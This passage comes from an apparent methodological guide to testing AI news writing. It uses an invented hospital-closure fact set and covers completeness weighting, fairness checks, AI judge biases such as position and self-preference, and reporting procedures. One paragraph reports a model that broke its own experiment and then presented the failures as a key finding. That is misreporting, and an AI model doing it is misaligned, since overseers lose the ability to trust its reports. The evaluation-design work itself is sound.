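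The article above earned credit for mentioning the twins, a detail the setter had planted to see whether a writer would leave it out. The fact set uses 20 words for the twins and 17 for the public meeting.

The background tier should have a weight of zero, because background in a 250-word news story takes space from better material, even though a little does no harm in a long answer about a dish. When a question has no checks in one tier, GAMUT already shares that tier's weight among the others. Applying that rule here gives the essential tier two-thirds of the weight and the valuable tier one-third. The article with the twins then scores 0.71 and the 237-word article scores 0.86, and the gap between them grows from 0.12 to 0.16.

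An editor who thinks readers need a particular background fact should move it up to "valuable", like the painted geese in the feature brief. A small weight for background is reasonable in a 900-word feature, which has more room.

Even without the background, a score of 1 is unrealistic because a good writer may have to drop something valuable to stay within 250 words. Articles by journalists working to the same limit show what score is achievable.

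### Voices, order and prominence

The feature version of the set might include interviews with five people: Whitlock, Marlow and the nurse-midwife, plus a paramedic and a retired doctor. An editor might want at least two of them but not mind which, and a flexible check allows for that. GAMUT would also add a bonus check for each person, one tier down. That suits an open-ended answer, but it would encourage a feature writer to squeeze in all five, so a newsroom should keep only the check for at least two. The two voices also shouldn't come from the same side. GAMUT splits mixed requirements into separate checks, so one could require Whitlock, who has to answer for the closure, and another could require at least one of the other four.

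Ellery also needs conditional requirements, which aren't among GAMUT's five types. A writer may leave the nurse out under the grading notes, but a simple checklist would then mark three valuable facts as missing: her allegation, Whitlock's refusal to discuss the timing and Renner's silence. The score should exclude these three checks if the article doesn't use the allegation. If it does, it must include both responses, and leaving one out should lower the score as much as a contradiction, since the omission may give readers a false impression. The rival birth count can work the same way, with an article required to name the source of any total it gives.

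GAMUT's order check passes an answer if the steps it includes are in chronological order, and ignores missing steps. News stories often start with the latest event, so a grader should ask whether a reader could work out the order in which the events happened. "The board voted to close the ward. A memo told staff that it would stay open" fails if the memo came before the vote, because it sounds as if the memo came later.

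A fact can also be present but buried. The 237-word article doesn't mention the public meeting until its last sentence, although the meeting is only a week away. For the news version, the setter could add a few prominence checks:

- The closure is in the first sentence.
- Corrin and the distance are in the first three paragraphs.
- The public meeting is in the first half.
- Any response to the nurse's allegation is in the same paragraph or the next one.

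IPSO also considers how prominent a claim is. It had Press Gazette put its correction under the headline because the original claim had been in the sub-headline. IPSO's *A question of accuracy* describes a newspaper that said in a prominent sub-heading that "medics" were balking at a 9.3 per cent pay offer. Only staff in a pay band that includes healthcare and catering assistants were eligible for that offer, and IPSO ruled the article misleading.

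The setter should write these checks before seeing any articles and keep them few, since a good writer may have a reason to hold back a fact. Most of them make no sense for a feature article.

### When editors disagree about the tiers

The tiers are one editor's opinion, even though a table makes them look objective. Another editor might well call Marlow essential, because she is the only patient in the story. That change alone would lower the score of the article with the twins from 0.66 to 0.60, so a difference of a few hundredths between two systems on one fact set means very little.

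It's better to have three editors sort the facts separately, using the brief but without seeing any articles. Each fact goes in the tier that at least two editors choose. If one editor calls a fact essential and another calls it background, they may be picturing different readers, and the brief may need rewriting. Chen and colleagues similarly used a third annotator to settle disagreements about which questions to keep.

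Some disagreements are genuine, though, and a vote hides them. An alternative is to give each fact its own weight. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have an AI judge rate every fact from 1 to 5, once for its relevance to the question and once for its importance among the available facts. They subtract 1 from each rating and divide by 4, so that a rating of 1 counts for nothing, and add the results. The completeness score is then

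weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all the facts

Editors could supply the ratings instead, and the average would reflect their disagreement. If two of three editors rated Marlow's importance at 5 and the third at 3, it would count for 0.83 out of 1. The drawback is that minor facts add up. Eight facts rated 2 would together count as much as two rated 5, which can't happen with GAMUT's fixed weights for each tier.

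Whichever method the tester chooses, it's worth recalculating the results separately with each editor's ratings. If the best system depends on the editor, the tester should report that in the published results.

### Why one human article is a poor answer key

Two good writers can choose different facts, so a model that chose well can still score low when its choices are compared with a journalist's. NewsAgent arrived at its very low scores through this kind of comparison, which would avoid all this work. Suppose two journalists each use all six essential Ellery facts and six of the ten valuable ones. Their completeness scores would be identical, but if they shared only two valuable facts, the F1 between their articles would be 0.67, or 0.33 for the valuable facts alone. A model that copied all of one journalist's choices, including the bad ones, would have an F1 of 1.

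Another shortcut is to count supported claims until they reach a target number. Jafari and colleagues call this brittle because the right number depends on the question and how much detail it requires. Counting would also give a mention of the 64 beds as much credit as the closing date.

Human articles are more useful for testing the tiers. If five journalists write from the file and none mentions a fact the setter ranked as essential, the ranking is probably wrong. The setter should apply that lesson to the next fact set, not this one.

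### Saying more and being right

The easiest way to make fewer mistakes is to say less. If each claim has a 98 per cent chance of being right, an article with 12 claims has a 78 per cent chance of containing no errors, compared with 45 per cent for one with 40. Reporting only the share of articles without errors would therefore favour very short articles.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to control this trade-off in biographies written by Mistral-7B, a small, old model. Telling the model to include only information it was 90 per cent confident about didn't help: 3.8 per cent of the biographies reached 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 5.5 per cent without the instruction. The researchers then trained the model on its own answers after deleting the facts it was least confident about. At the strictest setting, 23.6 per cent of its biographies were entirely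 correct, up from none, but stricter settings also produced biographies with fewer facts.

The hedged allegation, the conflicting birth counts and Renner's silence are the easiest facts to get wrong in the Ellery story. Without them, the story would differ little from the hospital's press release, but a model that had learned to avoid errors above all might leave out all three.

Writing more doesn't guarantee completeness either. On one set of questions, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on their list and covered 44 per cent of the list. GPT-4o mini covered 43 per cent with about five claims per fact, and the evidence supported a larger share of its claims. In GAMUT, Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer checks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but missed more of them, and their scores were within two points of each other.

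The trade-off between accuracy and completeness should be smaller when the writer works from a file. A model writing from memory runs out of facts it can state reliably, but the Ellery writer is given all 24 facts and can go wrong only by mishandling them or adding to them. We can therefore reasonably expect its articles to be both accurate and complete. Alongside the clean-article rate, the tester can publish the share of articles that were clean and contained every essential fact. The three-sentence article would count only towards the first figure.

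## Judging structure, fairness and prose

An article can be accurate and complete and still be badly written. Suppose a model used all six essential facts about Ellery but began like this:

> The board of Ellery County Hospital meets in the hospital cafeteria. On 8 January it voted 5 to 2 on the future of the maternity ward, a decision that underlines the challenges the ward faces. The ward, which needs nine night nurses and has five, will close on 1 March.

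A claim checker would have few objections to it, but any editor would rewrite it because the news comes last and the remark about challenges gives readers no information. The tester has to turn the editor's objections into questions that two graders would answer the same way.

### From standards to questions

"The story needs a strong opening" is a poor instruction for a grader, because one editor may want a striking detail and another a plain statement of the news. Narrower questions leave less room for taste:

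| Standard | Question for the grader | An Ellery article fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | After two sentences, can a reader say what is happening and whom it affects? | It starts with the cafeteria |
| Angle | Do the facts support the article's main point? | It blames the closure on falling births |
| Weight | Does each claim get the space and certainty that its evidence justifies? | The nurse's unproved allegation fills half the story |
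| Hearing | Does the article give each accused person's answer to the charge, or say that they gave none? | It reports the allegation but not Whitlock's refusal or Renner's silence |
| Clarity | Can a reader follow every sentence the first time? | It says that "overnight staffing considerations informed the determination" |
| Filler | Does every sentence add a fact, a voice or a necessary link? | It says that the closure "marks the end of an era" |

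The question about the opening is easy to test. Someone who hasn't seen the file reads the first two sentences and says what the story is about. After reading the opening above, they would say that a board had voted on something.

An angle is the focus a writer takes on a subject. The grader should write it in one sentence, then list the facts for and against it. Whitlock's reason for closing the ward was night staffing, and no entry gives births as the cause, so the facts don't support the angle "Falling births have closed the ward", though the large fall makes it tempting. Recent models still make this sort of mistake in other kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI has models attempt its employees' tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which it limited the length of other models' answers too tightly,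 so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

To measure filler, an editor can cross out every word that could be removed without losing information, and the grader records the share of words crossed out. In the opening above, the remark about challenges takes up nine of the 50 words, or 18 per cent. The share for a good article won't be zero, because some short sentences carry no facts but still help readers, for example by warning them that the story is about to change direction.

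### Fairness and false balance

Giving everybody a hearing doesn't mean giving every position equal weight. Suppose one of the two board members who voted against the closure had told the reporter that the ward had plenty of night nurses. A writer could report that in either of these ways:

> **Fair:** One of the two members who voted against the closure said the ward had enough night nurses, but board papers show that it needs nine and has five.
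>
> **False balance:** Board members disagree about whether the ward has enough night nurses.

Both sentences are accurate and mention the dissenting member, but only the fair one includes the fact that the board's own papers contradict that member. Without that fact, readers would think the number of nurses is a matter of opinion.

The nurse-midwife's allegation is different, because the file doesn't settle it. The sentence "Staff and managers disagree about when the hospital knew" presents one nurse's guess as the view of the staff and Whitlock's refusal to answer as a competing account, even though it sounds even-handed.

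For each dispute in the article, a grader can therefore ask whether the article includes the people it criticises, and whether a reader would come away with roughly the same idea of the evidence as somebody who had read the file. Counting the words each side gets is a bad substitute for either question, because a one-sentence denial may be all that the accused person offered.

### What a feature needs in addition

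A feature has to meet the same standards of fairness and clarity, but it can open without the news and has to hold the reader for much longer. Some extra questions for the 900-word Ellery feature might be:

- Does the opening scene have something to do with the closure?
- Does a paragraph near the top explain what the story is about and why the paper is running it now?
- Is there an open question, such as where Tessa Marlow will have her baby, that gives readers a reason to continue?
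- Does each person contribute something that nobody else in the article does?
- Does the ending add anything, or does it just return to the opening?

The writer should also present details without explaining what they mean. "The clock in Room 4 has stopped at ten past six" is a good sentence. "In Room 4, as in Ellery itself, time has stopped" is worse, because the writer interprets the clock for readers and leaves out the time it showed.

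Two editors could easily disagree about any of these, and an article might break one of the rules and still be the best in the test. The tester should therefore expect lower agreement on features and rely more on whole-article comparisons.

### Journalists' angles and models' plans

*Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how models choose angles. Its results are now out of date, but its method is still worth knowing. The researchers collected 656,523 news articles that linked to 250,224 press releases. They found some of these by starting from nine financial newspapers and others by starting from company press offices, since either route alone would have favoured certain companies or outlets.

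The researchers wanted articles that both conveyed a press release and challenged it. Two doctoral students labelled 1,100 pairs of articles and releases, and the team trained a program to do the same by checking which sentences in the release an article supported or contradicted. The program was moderately good at spotting articles that challenged the release, with an F1 of 0.73.

In a sample of 6,000 pairs, articles that contradicted the release more also tended to use more sources (the correlation was 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match). The quarter of articles with the highest contradiction scores used a median of nine sources, while the quarter with the lowest used three. This doesn't prove that extra sources make reporters more critical, since a reporter who already doubts a company will probably phone more people. Still, a fact set that is mostly a press release gives the writer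 little to challenge the release with. The Ellery file has board papers, a staff memo and the state's birth register for that purpose.

The team then took 300 articles that clearly challenged a press release. They gave each release to four models and asked for angles to pursue and the kinds of people or documents to consult. GPT-4 worked out which angle each journalist had taken from the finished article, another program extracted the sources, and GPT-4 compared both with the models' plans. These are the F1 scores, from 0 to 100:

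| Model | Angles | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4 | 56.3 | 21.2 |
| Command R 35B | 57.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-3.5, after extra training on journalists' plans | 63.6 | 27.9 |

The models found many of the journalists' angles but few of their sources. Showing the models six examples didn't help much, but extra training raised GPT-3.5's scores by about ten points. Two journalists rated the plans for creativity on a five-point scale, where a low score meant a surface-level rebuttal and 5 meant a novel direction. The journalists' angles and sources both scored higher than the models'.

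The models were at a disadvantage because they had only the press release, whereas the journalists had done their reporting by the time they settled on an angle. But the models also benefited from GPT-4's lenient grading. The researchers checked 60 of its decisions and agreed with 77 per cent. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4 had accepted vague or scattered plans that the researchers would have rejected.

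The models' interpretations of many press releases from Theranos, the disgraced blood-testing company, showed no sign of its troubles, even though these were in the news before the models' training ended. A reporter would want a model to draw on that news coverage, but a fixed-fact test such as the Ellery brief forbids it. The model can still raise possible problems in the list of questions at the end. Graders could score that list much as Spangher and colleagues scored sources, by asking whether a reporter would want to follow up each question.

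The models in that study are several generations old. More recent evidence comes from Epoch's tasks, which include drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. That resembles the 2024 pattern of good angles and poor plans for pursuing them, though research at Epoch is very different from covering a press release. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, and that they struggled to identify the key findings in research tasks.

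### Scoring one article or choosing between two

A grader can score each article on its own using questions like those above, or compare two articles and choose the better one.

A checklist shows what went wrong. If a system fails the question about openings on 12 of 20 articles, its users know what to fix, and they can compare this year's result with next year's. A checklist also helps an AI grader. RAND, an American research organisation, tested five models on material that included student essays. It found that a method using a single rubric, or set of marking criteria, cut grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than several complicated systems did.

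But a checklist can give a high score to an article that nobody would print. The best models in October met 65 per cent of Epoch's criteria, and Hong and colleagues still called that a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. So the tester should make some questions compulsory. For example, an Ellery article that leaves out the accused's side should fail, however good its prose is.

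Narrow questions work better than asking for a mark out of ten, because the marks vary from run to run. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of papers from ICLR, an AI conference. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten attempts for only 56.5 per cent of papers. This is a strict test, and a judge that gave its usual score 94 per cent of the time would pass it about as often. Even so, a one-point difference between two articles could be due to which run the tester happened to use.

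Asking a judge to choose between two articles avoids the need for a fixed scale. It suits prose because most editors can say which of two paragraphs reads better even if they can't define good writing. However, it only ranks the articles, so the winner may still be bad. It also takes more work. If four systems and one journalist each write an article from the same set of facts, there are five articles and ten possible pairs. Showing the judge each pair in both orders takes 20 decisions, compared with five checklists if each article is graded separately.

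It makes sense to use the checklist for structure and fairness, and comparisons for prose and for features as a whole. A judge making a comparison should still consider each quality before naming a winner, because that step substantially improved agreement between NewsAgent's judge and people.

### Forum AI's NewsBench

Forum AI's NewsBench, published in May 2026, is the fullest example of turning expert standards into AI judges. Forum AI builds expert-guided tests of AI, and this one grades models' answers to political questions, not news articles. The models may search the web. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) used 3,135 questions, about half of them from places such as Reddit. Experts and AI wrote the rest, and the team plans to replace about 500 questions each month.

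In its first phase, the team interviewed "Tier 1" experts (senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders) about how they judge political information. "Tier 2" experts, who are specialists in a subject, such as an investigative journalist with decades on one beat, tried out the resulting guidelines. The team revised these until the experts' agreement stopped improving. Tier 2 experts then labelled answers, claims and sources independently, and a Tier 1 expert settled their disagreements. This produced about 2,500 labelled items.

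In the second phase, the team wrote instructions for AI judges and compared the judges' verdicts with the experts' labels. Where agreement was low, an AI coding agent proposed changes to the instructions. The team repeated this until the results levelled off or reached a set target, then tested the judges on items it had held back.

### Krippendorff's alpha

To find out whether experts could apply the guidelines consistently, Wilde and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

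α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is reliable and anything under about 0.67 is too weak for firm conclusions.

The correction matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two editors decide whether the openings of 50 Ellery articles state the news:

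| Articles | Both say yes | Both say no | They disagree | Simple agreement | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most have good openings | 42 | 2 | 6 | 88% | 0.34 |
| About half have good openings | 22 | 22 | 6 | 88% | 0.76 |

In the top row, 90 of the editors' 100 answers are "yes", so random pairs of answers would differ only 18 per cent of the time. The editors differ on 12 per cent of articles, which is not much better than chance. In the bottom row, chance alone would produce disagreement about half the time, so 12 per cent is good. Reporting only "88 per cent agreement" hides this difference.

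These are Forum AI's results on the items it kept aside. The F1 scores are averages across the possible answers, so a judge can't do well just by always giving the commonest one:

| What the grader decides | Experts' α with one another | AI judge's F1 against the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types a source belongs to | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.95 |
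| Whether evidence supports a claim | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Whether a non-neutral answer leans left, right or neither | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The two columns use different scales, so 0.85 in one isn't better than 0.83 in the other. Surprisingly, experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. If their labels split roughly 80 to 20, as the sample was meant to, an alpha of 0.39 means they disagreed on about one claim in five. They disagreed mainly about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ about how much evidence "most" requires. A closed fact set should reduce such disputes, because everyone is looking at the same evidence.

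In another task, the team revised its guidelines for types of source, which raised agreement on the development items from 0.74 to 0.82. Low agreement among editors on an Ellery question may likewise mean the question needs rewriting.

### How experts defined neutrality

The experts designed a flowchart for judging neutrality instead of writing a single definition. It sorts questions into types, such as factual, loaded, or asking for a value judgement, and applies different rules to each. An answer to a loaded question should correct the false premise without overcorrecting, while an answer about values should present more than one view. The flowchart ends in a yes or no on whether the answer is neutral. If it isn't, another flowchart determines which way it leans. Forum AI keeps the full flowcharts secret, so outsiders can't check or reuse the rules.

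The idea is easy to reuse, though. In a fairness check for Ellery, the grader could first ask whether a sentence accuses anybody. If so, the grader would check who makes the accusation and whether the accused person's response is nearby. If not, the grader would check whether the sentence reports a dispute and, if it does, whether it gives the evidence on each side.

With the judges in place, Wilde and colleagues tested four models that were current in May:

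| Model | Neutral answers | Answers without a false claim | Source quality (0 to 100) | Direction of partisan answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 4.9 left for each one right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 12.7 left for each one right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 right for each one left |

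Claude cited the best sources but often made a false claim, while GPT-5.5 cited weaker sources but made false claims less often. Averaging the scores for sources and facts would have hidden these differences, which were the most useful results. Wilde and colleagues conclude that a test should report the two scores separately. A test of articles should likewise report a separate score for each quality, such as structure or fairness.

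One reason for caution about the column on false claims is that the judge for that task ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that came first. A judge from another company would make the result more convincing. Still, GPT-5.5 may well deserve its lead, and OpenAI's models didn't win on source quality, where GPT-5.2 was the judge.

The judge's test results also don't fit its later verdicts. The published averages imply that it wrongly rejected about 27 per cent of the supported claims in the test sample. Yet in the main results it labelled only 0.85 to 4.3 per cent of each model's claims false, which couldn't happen if it made mistakes at that rate. The test sample probably contained much harder claims than usual, which would make it a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on ordinary ones. A newsroom should test its judge on the same mix of articles it will grade.

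### Order and length

The most basic fault of AI judges is that the order of the articles can decide the winner. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers to 194 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders. The judges picked whichever answer came first 78 per cent of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55 per cent of pairs, and in 79 per cent for Gemma 2. A judge choosing at random would reverse itself only half the time, so noise can't explain this. These models are older and fairly small. Newer ones may be steadier, and a tester can check this in an afternoon.

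Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the position bias. But if the judge picks a different winner each time, the pair becomes a tie, and any real preference is lost. A judge like Gemma 2 would return ties for four pairs in five, which would accurately reflect its inconsistency but be little help in ranking systems.

Many judges also favour longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found this bias in three of the four judges it examined, but not in Skywork. The paper warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such biases. In news writing, this one would reward padding that an editor would cut. The word limit in the Ellery brief prevents most of this padding, as long as the tester enforces it.

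### Judges that favour their own family

A fair test of whether a judge favours its own model family keeps the answers the same and changes the judge, because the family's answers may simply be better. Awuni and colleagues had judges grade answers from a different-sized model in the same family rather than their own. The Qwen judge gave the Qwen model's answers 62 per cent of the available support, while judges from other families gave them 54 per cent, so most of that support came from quality. The Yi judge gave its family's answers slightly under half, but the other judges gave them only 42 per cent. All four judges favoured their own family by this measure, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

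Other recent measurements are similar or smaller. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison and found preferences of 3.8 and 2.6 points. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found only slight favouritism towards stories from models in the judge's own family. But training a judge to have a different character changed its scores for identical stories, so a tester should use the same version of the same judge throughout.

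A few points matter because the best systems are often closer than that. In the leaderboard that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison, neighbouring systems in the top ten were typically about one point apart.

A model's preference for its own work may be a bigger problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Hong reported that models even preferred their own output to better human work. That is the most worrying result for a test that compares models with journalists, because the bias would favour the models as a group. Better models may not fix this. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards themselves,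 and could be more biased.

Hiding who wrote each text does little to reduce bias in AI judges. In the medical study, naming the authors reduced the bias by only about 8 per cent, though the researchers had expected an increase. Removing the marking criteria didn't weaken the bias.

Awuni and colleagues' results suggest why. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families, and adjusting for this removed 61 per cent of the measured favouritism. They don't claim that predictability causes the favouritism. But if a judge rewards prose that resembles its own, it can favour its family's text even when the author's name is hidden.

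Shared opinions could have the same effect. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that a grader judging a subjective answer is in effect answering the question again, so a copy of the writer is more likely to agree. A model that opens the Ellery story with the 38-mile drive will probably also favor that opening when it grades the story.

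An AI judge that prefers AI writing isn't necessarily wrong, though. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of academic papers with reviews by well-paid experts, and the AI reviews did better on every measure tried. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, as the AI judge did. The editors' agreement makes the result much harder to dismiss as favouritism, which the AI judge's verdict alone could not have ruled out.

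### People have faults too

People disagree about writing, even when the choice isn't close, so no judge can agree with them much more often than they agree with one another. Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two researchers, who gave the same verdict on 66.5 per cent of 400 pairs of answers. The unsigned note *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* reports that experts grading complex professional work agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and that an AI grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time.

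Human graders may also mark an article down just because they suspect a machine wrote it. Chua describes a first novel by Thélyson Orélien that won rave reviews until critics, some using detection software, questioned whether he had written it with AI. He denied it, but the book lost its place in the running for a major prize, even though its text had not changed. The judges of an author's prize have good reason to care who chose the words, and Chua thinks readers of fiction and features do too. But a test of an article's quality has to set aside who wrote it.

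A tester can measure how large this prejudice is among editors, which that case doesn't show. The tester gives the same Ellery article to two groups of editors, telling one that a reporter wrote it and the other that an AI did. If the test uses a mixture of human and AI articles, and each appears under both labels, any consistent difference in marks between the labels must come from the label. The editors should agree in advance that some of what they are told may be untrue, and learn the truth afterwards. The same experiment is worth running on AI judges.

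### Reducing the bias

No single safeguard deals with all of these faults, so a tester needs several:

1. **Hide the authors.** Remove bylines, put every article in the same format and delete anything a chatbot adds around the story, such as an offer to revise it. After the grading, ask people which articles they think an AI wrote. If they guess well, and mark those articles lower, the blinding has failed.
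2. **Show each pair in both orders.** Count a win only if the judge picks the same article both times, and publish the share of pairs on which it changed its mind.
3. **Match the length.** Give all writers the same limit, and compare only articles of about the same length, say within 10 per cent. Padding the shorter one would defeat the purpose.
4. **Use several judges.** Choose them from different companies, and leave out any judge whose family wrote one of the two articles.
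5. **Have editors audit the results.** They should grade a random sample, without seeing the AI's verdicts, as well as the articles on which the judges disagree.

The choice of judges in step 4 can matter a great deal. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up changed 18.5 per cent of outcomes compared with a panel that represented all families equally. In CAREBench, the rankings stayed stable under most ways of grading, but not when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. A panel that weighted its three judges differently also agreed with people slightly better than one that weighted them equally. But a majority vote can't remove a fault that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long articles.

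The random sample in step 5 catches this kind of shared fault, which would never show up as a disagreement between judges. The editors should also grade some of the same articles so the tester can calculate their alpha. If they can't agree on whether the prose is clear, the tester has no standard for evaluating an AI judge.

Testers can also check a judge by damaging a good article on purpose. In the Ellery story, an editor might add 40 words of filler, move the closure to the fifth paragraph, or replace the fair sentence about night nurses with the falsely balanced one. The judge then compares the original with the damaged copy twice, once in each order. A judge that guesses will choose the original both times in a quarter of cases, and one that always picks the first article never will. If a judge notices when the main news has been moved down but keeps choosing the padded version, the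 tester can use it for structure and leave the prose to editors.

When an editor and an AI judge disagree, the editor is sometimes wrong. Forum AI had a senior fact-checker review more than 200 claims that its judge had called false and its experts had called true. In 60 per cent of them, the judge was right or the claim was open to real doubt. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The tester should therefore show editors the judge's reasons and let them change their minds before counting a disagreement as the judge's mistake.

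## Running the test and reporting the result

A test with good fact sets, checkers and judges can still mislead if one system gets a better prompt than another, or if the test is so small that the winner depends on chance. The tester should settle the procedure, including the calculations, before anyone writes an article. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI tests, includes a plan made in advance and a pilot run.

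### The procedure

1. Give every system the same fact set, brief and word limit, in a new conversation and with web search off.
2. Record the exact model version, the date, the full instructions and every setting, such as how long the model may reason before it writes.
3. Collect five articles per fact set from each system and grade all of them. A tester who keeps only the best of the five is testing the system together with its editor.
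4. Have at least two journalists write from each fact set, to the same brief and under a stated time limit.
5. Put all the articles in one format, remove the names, shuffle them and grade them together.

The test should use the settings the newsroom would use, including the "temperature", which controls how much a model's output varies. Lowering it makes the results look steadier, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour. In his example, a temperature of zero raises the expected score on a true-or-false test from 67 to 75 per cent, although the model has not improved.

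Models also don't always keep to a word limit. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had to ask an early OpenAI model for 25 words to get summaries of about 50. For Ellery, the tester could return an article that is too long once with a request to cut it, as an editor would, and report how often this happened. The tester should apply the same rule to the journalists.

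### Journalists with the same file

An hour is a reasonable limit for a 250-word story from 24 facts. The journalists can have a calculator and a spellchecker, but no web, phone or AI. With 60 fact sets and two articles from each, 12 journalists would write ten articles each, all from different sets. They should practise on a spare fact set first, or some will lose marks for misunderstanding the rules.

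*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, requires testers to state how much time people had and what resources they could use. People with too little of either do worse than they could, which makes the AI look better by comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against the standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

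*TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI's judgement in designing experiments, took unusual care over this. It paid its 24 experts to spend between four and 16 hours reading about the field before they began. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same time and computing power as the AI, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt became the standard, which is a demanding one. Comparing the better of two journalists with a model's average article would be unfair to the model, so the main comparison should be between averages.

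The report should also include speed and cost, as in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The cost of an AI article should include the time an editor spends checking it.

### Why a published article is not an equal comparison

Using published work would save the journalists' fees, but it can badly distort the comparison. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues began with two standard collections whose "summaries" are bullet points from CNN and the Daily Mail or the opening of a BBC story. Raters found only 64 per cent of these faithful to their articles, compared with 98 per cent of the OpenAI model's. The researchers then hired six freelance writers to summarise articles at the same length as the model. The freelancers scored 93 per cent, and in blind comparisons people liked their summaries and the model's about equally, which showed that most of the model's apparent lead had come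 from the poor human examples.

A published article can also draw on information the model doesn't have. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 AI articles written from datasets with published pieces, including some from the Economist. In one of the published pieces, a reporter blamed manufacturers for making products hard to repair. That explanation came from expert testimony, and the model could not have found it by analyzing a table of broken appliances.

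The AI also had advantages. It could search the web, and 14 of its 18 articles cited the human-written article they were compared with. Of 53 readers, 39 preferred the AI version and 13 the human one. An automatic checker traced 93 per cent of the AI's claims to their evidence but only 25 per cent of the journalists'. However, the AI supplied a log of its sources and calculations, and the journalists hadn't published one. Lin and colleagues say this gap doesn't reflect the quality of the journalism.

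A published story about a hospital closure would likewise lose marks for anything the reporter knew that wasn't in the fact set.

### Weighted averages and thresholds

Suppose a tester gives half the weight to the share of claims that the file supports, 30 per cent to completeness and 20 per cent to writing. Two invented systems, X and Y, score as follows:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
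| Supported claims (weight 0.5) | 97 | 98 |
| Completeness (weight 0.3) | 86 | 74 |
| Writing (weight 0.2) | 85 | 74 |
| Weighted average | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| Articles with a serious invention | 15% | 3% |
| Articles that pass the threshold | 85% | 97% |

X wins on the weighted average. But if any serious invention fails the whole article, Y wins easily.

A serious invention barely lowers the weighted average. Suppose an otherwise accurate article with 40 claims says that the state is investigating Dana Whitlock, which nothing in the file suggests. Its accuracy score falls from 100 to 97.5, and its weighted average falls by only 1.25 points. Slightly better prose could make up for that drop, though no editor would accept an invented investigation in return.

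The drawbacks of a threshold are that an article with one serious invention gets the same result as an article with ten, and that the result depends heavily on what counts as serious. A workable rule is that an error is serious if, after publication, the paper would print a correction or call a lawyer. The threshold should cover serious distortions as well as inventions, since a distortion such as "managers knew by the spring" could do as much damage as a made-up investigation.

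If the threshold covered only errors, the three-sentence article about the cafeteria would also pass. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in their test of questions about images by requiring each answer to cover the essential facts and contain no contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the first condition in 67.7 per cent of cases, the second in 58.8 per cent and both in 46.9 per cent. An editor needs the last figure, which can't be calculated from the other two.

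The tester should apply the threshold first and then report completeness and writing separately. A paper with a strong copy desk might still choose X, because its editors would catch most of the inventions, but Y is the better choice for a paper with one overworked editor.

### The clean-article rate

Many articles can be faulty even when the claim rate is high. If 99 per cent of claims are free of distortion and invention, and errors are independent, only about 67 per cent of 40-claim articles will be free of both (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67).

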